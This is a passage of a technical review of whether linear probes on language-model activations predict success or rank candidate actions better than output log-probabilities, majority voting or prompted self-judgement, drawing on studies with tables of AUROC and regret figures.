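Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Generalized Correctness Models*, using Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They fine-tuned each model to predict its own successes and the other's, from either the question alone or the question and the answer. Because fine-tuning changes the whole network, these predictors are critics built from the policies, not probes on frozen activations. The table gives their AUROCs.

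| Predictor | Llama's success, question only | Qwen's success, question only | Llama's success, with answer | Qwen's success, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.788 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.875 | 0.838 |

Xiao and colleagues emphasise accuracy. From the question alone, Llama predicted its own successes with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. That comparison isn't very informative, because Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always guessing "correct" would have done about as well. The AUROCs are more useful. By the formula above, the models' average advantage in predicting themselves was about 0.01 from the question alone, which is small enough to be noise. With the answer included, it was about −0.02. Qwen predicted Llama's successes much better than Llama did, probably because Qwen is stronger on this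 exam and was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

They then trained a single predictor, based on the smaller Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. Each record contained a question, the name of the model that answered it, the answer, and whether the answer was correct. For comparison, they trained a separate predictor for each model. The general predictor did better on all eight, with an average AUROC of 0.866 compared with 0.825. It also did better than a specialised predictor on Phi-3-mini (0.876 compared with 0.853), even though the general predictor's training data included no records from that model. They conclude that predicting correctness is mostly a skill that carries over from one model to another.

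This result is less decisive because the general predictor trained on about eight times as many examples as each specialised one and could check the answers against its own knowledge. Without the answers, its lead was 2 percentage points of accuracy. Still, if a model's weights held a lot of special information about its own successes, we'd expect it to have a clear advantage in the question-only comparison, and neither Llama nor Qwen did.

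### Testing where models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons like this can hide information a model has about itself. They distinguish public information, which any model can extract from the question, from private information, such as whether this particular model recalled the fact it needs.

Their experiment comes close to the feature swap described above. They predicted which questions Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B would answer correctly. Three of their datasets test factual knowledge (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two test mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). Each model answered each question once. They fitted linear probes to activations from the last token of the question, before any answer, at every fifth layer. To predict Llama's successes, for example, they fitted one probe to Llama's activations and others to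 those of Qwen, Gemma and an embedding model with 8 billion parameters. They averaged the AUROCs over layers so that a chance high score at one layer would not decide which source predicted best.

On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no general advantage. In mathematics, the other sources did as well for all three models, and on factual questions, other models' activations did as well for Llama and Qwen. Gemma's own activations predicted Gemma slightly better than the others did, but they also predicted the other models unusually well, so Gemma probably just had better features.

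However, the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. On average, a pair of models agreed in correctness on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. If each model's activations showed perfectly whether that model could recall an answer, a probe on Qwen's activations would be right about Llama on about 80% of factual questions, without any access to Llama's private information. A tie could therefore mean that neither model has private information, or that both do and one model's can be used to predict the other's correctness.

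Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all kinds of questions but tested them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Within that set, Llama is right exactly when Qwen is wrong, so a probe trained there on Qwen's activations could learn to detect Qwen's success and reverse the answer. It would then appear to have information about Llama's internals.

On factual questions, each model's own activations now did better than the best other source in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and the differences were statistically significant. The advantage was about 5% of the distance between that source and a perfect score. In mathematics, the model's own activations had no advantage, and the other sources sometimes did better. Probes with a hidden layer showed the same pattern.

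The factual advantage is real but small. With a 32-billion-parameter model added as another source, the advantage for the three original models was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC, and seven of the nine differences were significant. The reported figures imply that the models' own activations reached only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disputed questions. The advantage was larger in the best layers, between 0.030 and 0.081.

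The test also puts the other model's activations at a disadvantage. Across all questions, Qwen's recall is good evidence that Llama is right too, so a probe on Qwen's activations learns to rely on it. On the disputed questions, that evidence is misleading every time, so Llama's activations could give better predictions there even if they contained no private information. This can't explain the whole result, because two models without private information should tie, and each model's own activations won in every pairing on factual questions. At least two of the three models must have some private information. But the advantage on disputed questions is a poor measure of how much that information would help on ordinary ones, where it made almost no difference.

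On factual questions, the advantage was near zero in the early layers, appeared roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, and then grew. This pattern is consistent with fact recall, which depends on what each model stored during training, so the private information might come from that recall. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem itself, which every model receives as input.

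In a further experiment, they replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns and ran the target model on that list. Probes on the resulting activations kept between 54% and 75% of the original above-chance performance on the factual datasets, and 76% on MATH. On GSM1K, which consists of short word problems, the probes fell to chance. So for most of these datasets, much of a probe's performance comes from the question's topic rather than the specific question asked.

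### Shared information can still belong to the policy

People who think policies represent value can reasonably reply that a tie with a control probe doesn't rule this out. Two strong chess programs will usually agree on who is winning, so a probe on one program's activations might predict the other's results even if both programs have their own estimate. Similar policies have similar values in most states, so if they all represented value, we'd expect their activations to be nearly interchangeable for predicting it. Representing value also can't require that the information exist nowhere else, since activations never hold more information about an input than the input itself does.

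The reply works well against ties between similar models, because those comparisons test whether a policy has private information about its own success, and a policy could represent value without such information. It works less well against a tie with an embedding model, which doesn't answer questions, and hardly at all against a tie with an untrained copy. If a probe does equally well on a network that has no value estimate, its score gives us no reason to think the policy has one. The policy may still have one, but showing this takes other evidence, such as an experiment that changes the activations and observes what the policy does.

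Even if a probe predicts success better from the policy's activations than from another model's, that doesn't show that the policy has an internal estimate of success. If a model's activations record whether it recalled a fact, a probe trained on graded answers will learn that recall goes with success. The probe then combines a signal specific to the policy with a general rule learned from the labels. The result of Ashuach and colleagues fits this explanation at least as well as it fits an internal estimate, because the policy's activations had an advantage only where recall matters most. An internal estimate that also covers mathematics might exist, but it would have to contain the same information about success that a probe can get from other models' activations.

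### What a test for choosing actions would need

All three studies of question-answering are mainly about state value, which can't distinguish between answers to the same question. Distinguishing between them may be much harder. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts at the same task, early predictors of failure, including probes on activations, reached an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.55.

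The same feature swap would work for actions with a few changes. Researchers would sample several candidate actions from one policy at the same state and estimate each one's value with repeated rollouts. They would run the state and each candidate through the policy, an untrained copy of the policy, a similar model and an embedding model, and fit the same probe to each set of activations. They would compare the probes by pairwise accuracy and regret on held-out states. If the probe on the embedding model's features picked equally good actions, the policy's activations would have no special role in the selection.

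Researchers could also adapt the method of testing where models disagree, by looking for pairs of candidate steps whose order by value reverses when a different policy continues from them. For example, a difficult shortcut may be the best next step for a strong model and a bad one for a weak model. A probe that tracks only general quality would order such a pair the same way for both policies and be wrong about one of them. The true differences in value would have to be large compared with the noise in the estimates, so the test would need many rollouts.

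*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) comes closest to this. The model has 2.6 billion parameters and runs each token through its layers four times. Kirin sampled four answers to each of 1,164 synthetic logic questions and fitted a linear probe to the activations over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only answers that hadn't yet stated a conclusion. In 73 test pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (95% interval, 64% to 83%). Scoring the answers from token probabilities and facts about the question gave 52%.

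But a classifier that only counted the words in the same text, giving more weight to rare ones, got 75%, and a fine-tuned text classifier got 72%. In most pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner. Over a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe got 76% on pairs like these and 52%, close to chance, on the rest, so it was probably detecting haste. On an earlier set of questions, the probe beat the fine-tuned classifier when Kirin counted all the pairs, but not clearly on the test pairs alone. On school mathematics problems, and on a second version of the model, the results were too uncertain to show whether the probe could tell right answers from wrong ones.

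Kirin also compared features from two models for ranking finished answers to the same question. Probes on the looped model put one of the best answers first in 62.7% of cases, compared with 54.4% for probes on MiniCPM-2B, an ordinary model of similar size that differs from the looped model in many other ways. The answers came from public datasets with quality labels, not from either model, so the gap doesn't show whether either model's features carry special information about where its own actions lead.

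## Whether output probabilities rank actions as well

A policy already scores its candidate actions by giving each one a probability. Training raises the probability of actions that led to success or that skilled people took, so the more probable candidate should usually be the better one. According to the third view, choosing the most probable candidate would work as well as using a value probe. This method needs no labels or access to the activations, and the policy computes the probabilities anyway. In its strongest form, this view holds that a probe, however accurate, hasn't been shown to be useful until selecting with it yields better actions than selecting by output probability from the same candidates.

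*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives this some support. It compares base language models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. When each model always takes its most probable token, their choices differ at only 1.0% to 4.1% of positions. Substituting the trained model's token at those positions gives the base model the trained model's full accuracy, while substituting a random token from the base model's top 20 doesn't help. The first result is guaranteed, because the substitutions turn the base model's text into the trained model's, but it is surprising that so few are needed. So at 96% to 99% of positions, the base model's most probable token is already the one a better policy would pick.

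But the whole difference in accuracy comes from the few remaining positions, where the better policy doesn't choose the base model's most probable token. The base model's uncertainty is enough to find most of these positions, but not to determine which token to take. We should therefore look at these uncertain positions to see whether a value probe can add anything to the output probabilities.

### Log-probability, entropy and agreement

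A language model gives an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$ the log-probability

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. No term in the sum is above zero, so the sum favours short answers. Dividing by $T$ is the usual remedy. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) does this when it ranks multiple-choice answers, so that short ones such as "(0,0)" don't win too easily. The average has the opposite weakness, because a long answer can bury one doubtful token among many predictable ones. Suppose one answer has 10 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, and another has 50 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each. The sums are −2.23 and −2.56, so the short answer wins. The averages are −0.22 and −0.05, so the long one wins. Neither result tells us which answer is right.

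Length alone is sometimes a good signal. On one set of logic questions, Kirin gave a selector only the length and format of each answer, and it picked a right answer for 35 of 39 questions, one more than a probe did. A log-probability that mostly tracks length could therefore do well or badly for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reasoning.

Output probabilities can also misrank answers because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Suppose a policy gives the right answer 60% of the time, split evenly among three wordings, and a wrong answer 40% of the time, always in the same words. The most probable text is wrong even though the policy is usually right. Similarly, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that rewards computed from a model's log-probabilities depend more on exact wording than rewards from a linear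 layer on its activations.

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible actions:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The entropy of the next-token distribution is a property of the state, so it is the same for every candidate next token and can't rank them. It can rank finished answers, which pass through different states, if we average it over each answer's tokens. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses such an average, over up to 20 tokens, as a baseline for a probe on medical questions. A low average means that the model usually put most of its probability on a few tokens, which may only be because the text is formulaic.

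Agreement is the share of sampled answers that reach the same conclusion. The same medical study draws three samples and counts how many match the answer the model gives when it always takes its most probable token. The score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Each question gets only one score, so this version can't be used to choose between answers. Majority voting can, because it counts how many samples support each answer.

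As the number of samples grows, an answer's share of the vote approaches the total probability that the policy gives to that answer, over all wordings and lines of reasoning. Agreement is therefore also an output probability, with the effect of phrasing removed. It doesn't correct errors that the policy makes often. If a policy reaches one particular wrong answer half the time and the right answer 30% of the time, extra samples only make the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer. Agreement also requires candidates that can match, and two robot movements or two long proofs rarely match.

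Majority voting is hard to beat on questions with short answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) used a linear probe to choose among as many as 32 answers to the same question. At every layer and every number of samples, the probe's picks were about as accurate as majority voting and far less accurate than a perfect selector's. Among answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was 0.650 for one model and 0.637 for another, no better than that of answer frequency. Yuan and colleagues' probe did worse than majority voting. A probe has the advantage of being able to score a single answer, whereas a vote needs several, but in reranking several answers already exist.

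### Whether probable answers are correct

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested the link between probability and correctness by generating text in eight ways with Qwen and Olmo models on six benchmarks, which include mathematics, medicine and code. When they pooled the questions in a benchmark, more probable answers were usually right more often. For one model on MATH500 the correlation was almost perfect, but they computed it from the averages of ten groups of answers, which hides most of the scatter. Base models, which have had only their initial training, showed the reverse on a test of following instructions.

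Among repeated answers to the same prompt, the relationship mostly disappeared. The correlations were often weak and about as likely to be negative as positive. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* found a similar drop for its own measure of certainty. Like many probes, log-probability therefore ranks answers to the same question poorly, so a probe with a poor within-question score may still beat it.

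Zenn and Geiping also checked whether pushing a model towards more probable text makes it more accurate. One of their methods, power sampling, draws whole answers with probability proportional to $p(y\mid x)^\alpha$, where a larger $\alpha$ favours probable answers more strongly. If $f(y)$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[f(y)] = \mathrm{Cov}_{p_\alpha}\big(f(y),\,\log p(y\mid x)\big)$$

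Accuracy on a prompt rises with $\alpha$ only if right answers to that prompt tend to be more probable than wrong ones. If there is no such tendency, favouring probable answers doesn't help, and if right answers tend to be less probable, it lowers accuracy. In their experiments, changing a method's settings almost always produced more probable text, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. Log-probability was most informative where the model was already fairly accurate, so it is a poor guide on the hard problems for which people most want a selector.

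### What an ideal policy's probabilities reveal

The best theoretical argument for output probabilities is about how much training has changed them. Developers often train a language model to earn reward while staying close to a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the same model before this stage of training. For each action the model pays a penalty of $\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the reward for taking action $a$ plus the value of the state it leads to, with all later penalties counted. At each state, the best policy maximises

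$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left[Q^*(s,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right]$$

To find the maximum, define a policy that starts from the reference and shifts probability towards high-value actions:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}$$

Here $Z(s)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $Q^*$ and putting the result into the first expression turns it into

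$$\beta\log Z(s)-\beta\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi^*(a\mid s)}$$

The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy, and the value of the state is $V^*(s)=\beta\log Z(s)$. Taking logarithms in the definition of $\pi^*$ then gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

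The right-hand side is the advantage. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives this relation for language models token by token, though its definition of $Q^*$ includes the reference term. The formula that Xu and colleagues used to motivate their search for value is the special case in which the reference gives every action the same probability.

Picking the most probable action can fail even for an ideal policy, because its probabilities also depend on the reference policy. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2, the reference goes left 70% of the time and right 30%, and the values of left and right are 0.5 and 0.6. The ideal policy then goes left 59% of the time and right 41%, so left is still more probable although right has the higher value. The log-ratios, multiplied by $\beta$, are −0.036 for left and +0.064 for right. Ranking by these puts right first, and they differ by exactly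 0.1, the true difference in value.

When we add up the log-ratios over a complete answer's tokens, the values of the intermediate states cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value is the same for every answer, so the summed log-ratio would rank the answers by reward without a correction for length. If real policies were ideal in this sense, we wouldn't need a value probe to choose actions.

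Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, every language model is the optimal policy for some reward. This limits the argument, because the result holds even for a model that nobody has trained to succeed at anything, and so doesn't show that the reward is correctness. A model trained to imitate text gives high probability to what people commonly write, including their common mistakes, so it is in effect optimal for a reward that favours typical text.

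Reinforcement learning on success brings the reward closer to the right one, but training stops well short of the optimum. The model trains on a limited number of attempts, and it uses the same weights in every state, so a change that helps in one state can distort the probabilities in others. Some training methods also use a different penalty, or none. Small distortions can reverse the order of candidates whose values are close, as they usually are in Yang and colleagues' data.

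An experiment by Rafailov and colleagues shows these limits. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts with direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to give the better summary in each pair a higher log-ratio than the worse one. They then used beam search, which keeps several partial texts at once and extends the most probable ones. With five beams, the model's summaries beat the preferred human-rated ones more often, by 10 to 15 percentage points. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and did worse. A more thorough search should not make the summaries worse if the model's probabilities are those of an ideal policy for what readers want, so this model's probabilities were not. The token-level log-ratios did single out the false words in one example, where the researchers had inserted a false salary and job title into a summary.

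### Choosing the next token

Yang and colleagues compared a probe with output probabilities on the same candidates, at uncertain points where the probabilities might be wrong. They took 500 problems that Qwen3-1.7B had solved in two to six of eight attempts. In one solution to each, they picked a position where the entropy of the next token was high (in the top 5% for all but four problems) and kept every token with a probability of at least 1%. This gave 2,715 candidates, and they ran 128 continuations from each to estimate its value. The estimates differed by more than sampling noise would explain. In 5,000 simulations where all the candidates at a position had the same value, the estimates never varied as much as the real ones did.

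The study compared its probes with five baselines. Two used the policy's probabilities, one directly and the other as ranks. A third was a probe on the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token before the network processes its context. The fourth used only the overall size of the activations, and the fifth picked at random. In the table, the pairwise score is an AUROC for pairs of candidates at the same position, in percent, and regret is in percentage points of success.

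| Selector | Pairwise score | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 3.55 |
| Log-probability | 50.9 | 3.46 |
| Probability rank | 52.4 | 3.46 |
| Token embedding | 52.2 | 3.40 |
| Activation size | 53.2 | 3.38 |
| Best value probe | 58.7 | 3.23 |

The probe did best on both measures, and log-probability was barely better than chance. The pairwise score depends on how far apart a selector's numbers are as well as on their order, so a gap of a few points may not reflect better ordering. For example, log-probability and probability rank put the candidates in the same order and therefore have the same regret, yet their pairwise scores differ by 1.5 points. For the larger Qwen3-8B, they differ by 4.3 points (48.2 and 52.5). Regret avoids this problem. Measured by regret, the probe's choice at a single position was worth 0.23 percentage points more than the most probable token, which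 is small, though a solution has many such positions.

The pattern was similar in the other models. On Qwen3-8B, the best probe scored 62.0 and had a regret of 3.56, compared with 3.86 for a random choice and 4.12 for the most probable token. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe scored 62.3 and had a regret of 4.59, compared with 4.90 for a random choice and 5.09 for the most probable token. In both models, taking the most probable token was slightly worse than picking at random.

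These positions are the hardest test for log-probability because high entropy means that the policy has no strong preference. Yang and colleagues also tested positions of intermediate entropy, from the 85th to the 95th percentile, in the same solutions, where log-probability scored 54.9. They tried twelve versions of the probe, reusing the activation dimensions found in the main set. The probes scored between 47.6 and 60.5, and nine scored below log-probability. All twelve had lower regret than the most probable token, so for those nine, which selector is better depends on the measure. Log-probability may do better still at positions where the policy is nearly certain, but a selector seldom has much to choose between there.

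### Picking the best of 672 probes

The probe's 58.7 is the best pairwise score from a search over 672 combinations, whereas log-probability has no settings to choose. Yang and colleagues tried three kinds of activation, 28 layers and eight probe sizes. They fitted each probe's weights on problems other than the ones they scored it on, but they used those same scores to choose the layer and size.

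Part of the probe's 8.7-point margin over chance is probably luck. Its score rests on 729 pairs from 199 problems, which suggests a standard error of about 2 to 3 points. By a rough calculation, the best of 100 independent probes that had learned nothing would be expected to score between 55 and 57.5. The 672 combinations may amount to far fewer independent tries, because neighbouring layers give similar results, and high scores did cluster in particular layers instead of appearing at random.

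Probes on random dimensions or shuffled labels scored between 49.6 and 50.5. These scores rule out a fault in the fitting procedure, but Yang and colleagues ran the controls only on four combinations they had already picked. To measure the effect of the search, they would have to repeatedly shuffle the labels, rerun the whole search and record the best score.

### Letting the probe choose during generation

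Their online test gives better evidence, because it measures success on newly generated solutions. They fitted a probe on 400 of the problems and tested it on the other 100, with two solutions each. Every strategy shared the same first 4,000 tokens. Over the next 4,000, each strategy chose its own token at up to 8, 16, 32 or 64 uncertain positions. They then used 128 continuations from the result to measure the chance of success. Ordinary sampling succeeded 50.21% of the time. The table gives the percentages for the other strategies.

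| Maximum number of choices | Random plausible token | Most probable token | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 51.63 | 52.23 | 50.81 |
| 16 | 52.21 | 50.64 | 52.29 |
| 32 | 51.26 | 52.07 | 53.87 |
| 64 | 51.84 | 50.56 | 54.51 |

With 64 choices, the probe beat the policy's most probable token by 3.96 points (95% interval 0.63 to 7.62). In an appendix, its gain over a random plausible token was 2.67 points, but the interval, −0.75 to 6.22, includes zero. The experiment was therefore too small to show that the probe was better than choosing a plausible token at random.

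The advantage over the most probable token is also clear only at the largest budget. With 32 choices it was 1.80 points (interval −1.44 to 5.20), and with eight the probe did worst of the three strategies. The probe's success rate rose with every increase in the number of choices, as we'd expect from a weak signal that accumulates, while the other two showed no trend. The results are noisy, though. Ordinary sampling had a success rate of 47.0% in the first set of solutions and 53.4% in the second.

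The 100 test problems weren't used to fit the probe's weights, but they had helped to choose its layer and size. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the 61 problems that had contributed no pairs to the pairwise score. With 64 choices, the probe gained 4.7 points over ordinary sampling (0.65 to 9.54), which suggests that the result doesn't depend on this overlap. On these 61 problems, they compared the probe only with ordinary sampling.

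### Agents that use Bash, SQL and Python

Output probabilities seem to work better when a selector uses their whole pattern. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tried to predict whether coding agents would complete each of 200 tasks in a Linux shell (Bash), 1,014 in a database (SQL) and 971 in a Python interpreter. The agents had up to ten turns per task, and in each turn they did some reasoning, took one action and saw its result.

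Mammen and colleagues trained four predictors on the outcomes and compared them. The simplest used the average probability of the tokens the agent wrote. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, a method from earlier work, used 48 measures of those probabilities, such as how they changed from step to step. The other two used activations. One took 28 measures of how the activations moved during the attempt. The other, the action probe, averaged the final-layer activations at the end of each action, compressed them to 64 numbers and applied logistic regression. The table gives their AUROCs.

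| Model and task | Average probability | Probability pattern | Activation movement | Action probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B, Bash | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen-14B, SQL | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen-14B, Python | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen-7B, Bash | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen-7B, SQL | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| Qwen-7B, Python | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
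| DeepSeek-6.7B, Bash | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek-6.7B, SQL | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek-6.7B, Python | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

The pattern of probabilities did better than their average in all nine cases, so a study that compares a probe only with average probability understates how well the outputs perform. The action probe beat the pattern by 0.06 on average, but it did worse for DeepSeek on Bash (0.650 compared with 0.698). That difference could easily be chance, because DeepSeek completed only about 45 of the 200 tasks. The measures of activation movement did better than both in this case.

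The experiment can't show which predictor is better at judging actions. The agents always took their most probable token, so each made only one attempt at each task, and every pair of a success and a failure comes from two different tasks. A predictor can tell the success from the failure because the first task was easier or because the agent's commands were better, and one attempt at each task isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Adding tasks doesn't help, because each new task adds only one outcome and has its own unknown difficulty.

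The action probe can also use information other than the quality of the action. By the second turn, the activations it reads reflect any error messages the shell or database has returned. Those messages affect the probability pattern only through their effect on later tokens. A predictor that read the task and the messages as plain text would show how much of the probe's lead comes from them. Testing the choice of actions would still require sampling several commands at the same point.

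### When an internal signal saves samples

Even if agreement picks equally good answers, it requires several samples, and an internal signal might show when extra samples are worth drawing. Mehta (2026) tested this in *When Agents Commit Too Soon* and first reported that a signal from activations beats an output-based rule only at about two samples.

Mehta's signal is the average similarity between an agent's activations across several runs on the same question. It is not a value probe, because it isn't trained on outcomes. High similarity means the runs have settled on the same interpretation, but that interpretation may be wrong. On one set of questions, average similarity was 0.935 when the runs settled on a wrong answer and 0.903 when they settled on a right one, which is not a significant difference.

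The test used 150 questions from MuSiQue, which require an agent to combine facts from several documents. Llama-3.1-70B answered 59% correctly in a single run, and voting over several runs added 9 points. Mehta then gave more samples to questions on which the agent hadn't settled. With the same sampling budget, this was 1.5 to 3.5 points better than sampling every question equally. But a simpler rule, which stops sampling once the answers agree, did at least as well when the budget exceeded three samples.

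The activations gave little advance warning, either. A reading at the fourth step, which had worked on an easier benchmark, was unrelated to where extra samples helped. The reading that worked came from the final step, when the agent is about to answer and anyone can compare the answers directly. This is fair evidence against using internal signals to decide how much to sample. It has less bearing on ranking, because the signal never scored one candidate against another.

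Mehta also trained probes on the easier benchmark to predict whether individual runs would be right. They failed, with AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.56. However, the agent got 64 of the 100 questions right in all ten runs and 23 wrong in all ten, so only 13 had both right and wrong runs. A method that depends on differences between runs of the same question had very little to learn from, so its failure is weak evidence that no such signal exists.

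### A direct comparison

Yang and colleagues' design is the right starting point, but it needs stronger output baselines. One is the log-ratio to the reference policy, which has theoretical support and only requires running that earlier model on the same text. Another is a small model trained on many features of the output probabilities, with the same labels as the probe. Without this trained baseline, a probe may win only because it had training data. When the candidates are whole answers, the comparison should also include majority voting.

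Researchers would choose the probe's layer and size on separate problems, then compare the selectors by regret, or by success in an online test, and report an interval for the difference between each pair. If the probe's true advantage over a random plausible token is the 2.67 points that Yang and colleagues measured, an online test would need about 350 problems instead of 100 to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

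A final comparison would test whether adding the probe's score to the trained output features leads to better choices of action than using those features alone. If it does, the activations contain useful information about the candidates that the probabilities lack. If it doesn't, and the test included enough problems to detect a worthwhile gain, the third view is right for that policy and task, and collecting labels to train the probe isn't justified.

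## Whether asking the model works as well

Prompting a language model to judge its own candidate actions requires no labels or access to activations. It might also reveal mistakes that the output probabilities don't reflect, because the model processes the whole candidate before judging it. If these judgements select actions as well as a value probe does, that also supports the third view, although prompting takes more compute than using probabilities the policy has already computed.

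### Four ways to ask

The simplest way to ask the model is to request a stated confidence, such as "90%" or "almost certain". Researchers can also ask whether a candidate is right and measure the probability the model gives to the word "True". A third option is to ask the model to score each candidate, say from 1 to 10, which suits steps that are better or worse rather than right or wrong. Researchers can also show the model two candidates and ask which is better.

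Each pair of candidates should be compared in both orders, because models often favour a candidate for its position. Let $d$ be the strength of the model's preference for A over B and $b$ its bias towards the first position, both in log-odds. The log-odds of choosing the first candidate are $d+b$ when A comes first and $-d+b$ when B does, so half the difference is $d$. Suppose the model chooses the first candidate with probability 0.75 when that is A and 0.60 when it is B. The model favours whichever candidate comes first, but combining the two answers gives $d \approx 0.35$, which means it would choose A about 59% of the time without the position bias. Comparing every pair of $K$ candidates in both orders takes $K(K-1)$ questions, which is 12 for four candidates and 240 for 16.

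Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced the second method, called P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, code and other tasks. P(True) distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and larger models did better, although models tended to overestimate how plausible their own answers were. Giving the model solved examples of the judging task mainly brought its probabilities closer to the true success rates and improved AUROC less. Showing it many of its own answers to the question before it judged one of them could improve its judgement significantly.

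P(True) has more in common with a probe than it may seem. In most language models, the score for each possible next token is a weighted sum of the final activations $h$, with weights $u$ that belong to that token. If we compare only "True" and "False", then

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_{\text{True}}-u_{\text{False}})\cdot h}}$$

This is the formula for a logistic probe. The weights come from the model's own training instead of a researcher's labels, and the model computes $h$ after reading the question about the candidate.

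Later work made P(True) look less dependable. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared it with the length-averaged probability of the model's answer on two multiple-choice tests. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, P(True) raised AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On TruthfulQA, which invites common misconceptions, it raised the same model's AUROC from 0.593 to 0.667 but lowered that of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 0.614 to 0.494. For a smaller Qwen model, P(True) scored 0.548 with one wording of the question and 0.620 with another, while the answer's probability scored 0.611, so the wording determined which signal looked better. These scores compare answers to different questions. Phalod also used the probability of a single token, so the DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason at length, could not do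 so.

### Four candidates at 90%

Suppose a policy proposes four actions that succeed 80%, 60%, 50% and 30% of the time, and the model states 90% confidence in each. A selector that uses stated confidence has to pick at random, so it succeeds 55% of the time and its regret is 25 percentage points. With enough labelled data, researchers could correct the 90% to 55%, but all four actions would still have the same score and the choice would still be random.

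Now suppose the model outputs 99%, 97%, 96% and 94%. These estimates are even more overconfident, but the selector still picks the best action every time. Overconfidence harms selection only if it gives different candidates the same score or changes their order.

Such ties are the norm in small models. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters put 87% to 97% of their numeric confidences at the top of the scale. The few answers with lower confidence still raised AUROC above chance, to between 0.527 and 0.683. Ties can also distort the evaluation. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that common software interpolates between tied scores when it measures how accuracy rises as a model withholds its least confident answers. This makes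 stated confidence look better than it is.

A big advantage of asking is that the model can do more work. A probe can only use what the policy had computed by the time it finished the candidate. A model that judges the candidate can substitute the answer back into the equation or trace the code line by line, and may find an error that left no clear sign in the original activations. But asking can still do worse than a probe, even with more reasoning. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), linear models fitted to activations with a few dozen labels often estimated economic statistics better than the language models' written answers did, and this was also true for a reasoning model.

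### Probes and stated confidence

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, probed models that often reach an answer, recheck it and try again. They split each chain of reasoning at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", and had another language model label each intermediate answer right or wrong. They then trained a small probe to predict those labels from the activations at the end of each piece. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on mathematics problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles.

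They also stopped the reasoning at the first answer the probe scored above a threshold. On the mathematics problems, this used 24% fewer tokens and got 88.2% right, compared with 88.6% without stopping. A stricter threshold used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers got 82.5% right, compared with 87.4% using the probe for a similar number of tokens.

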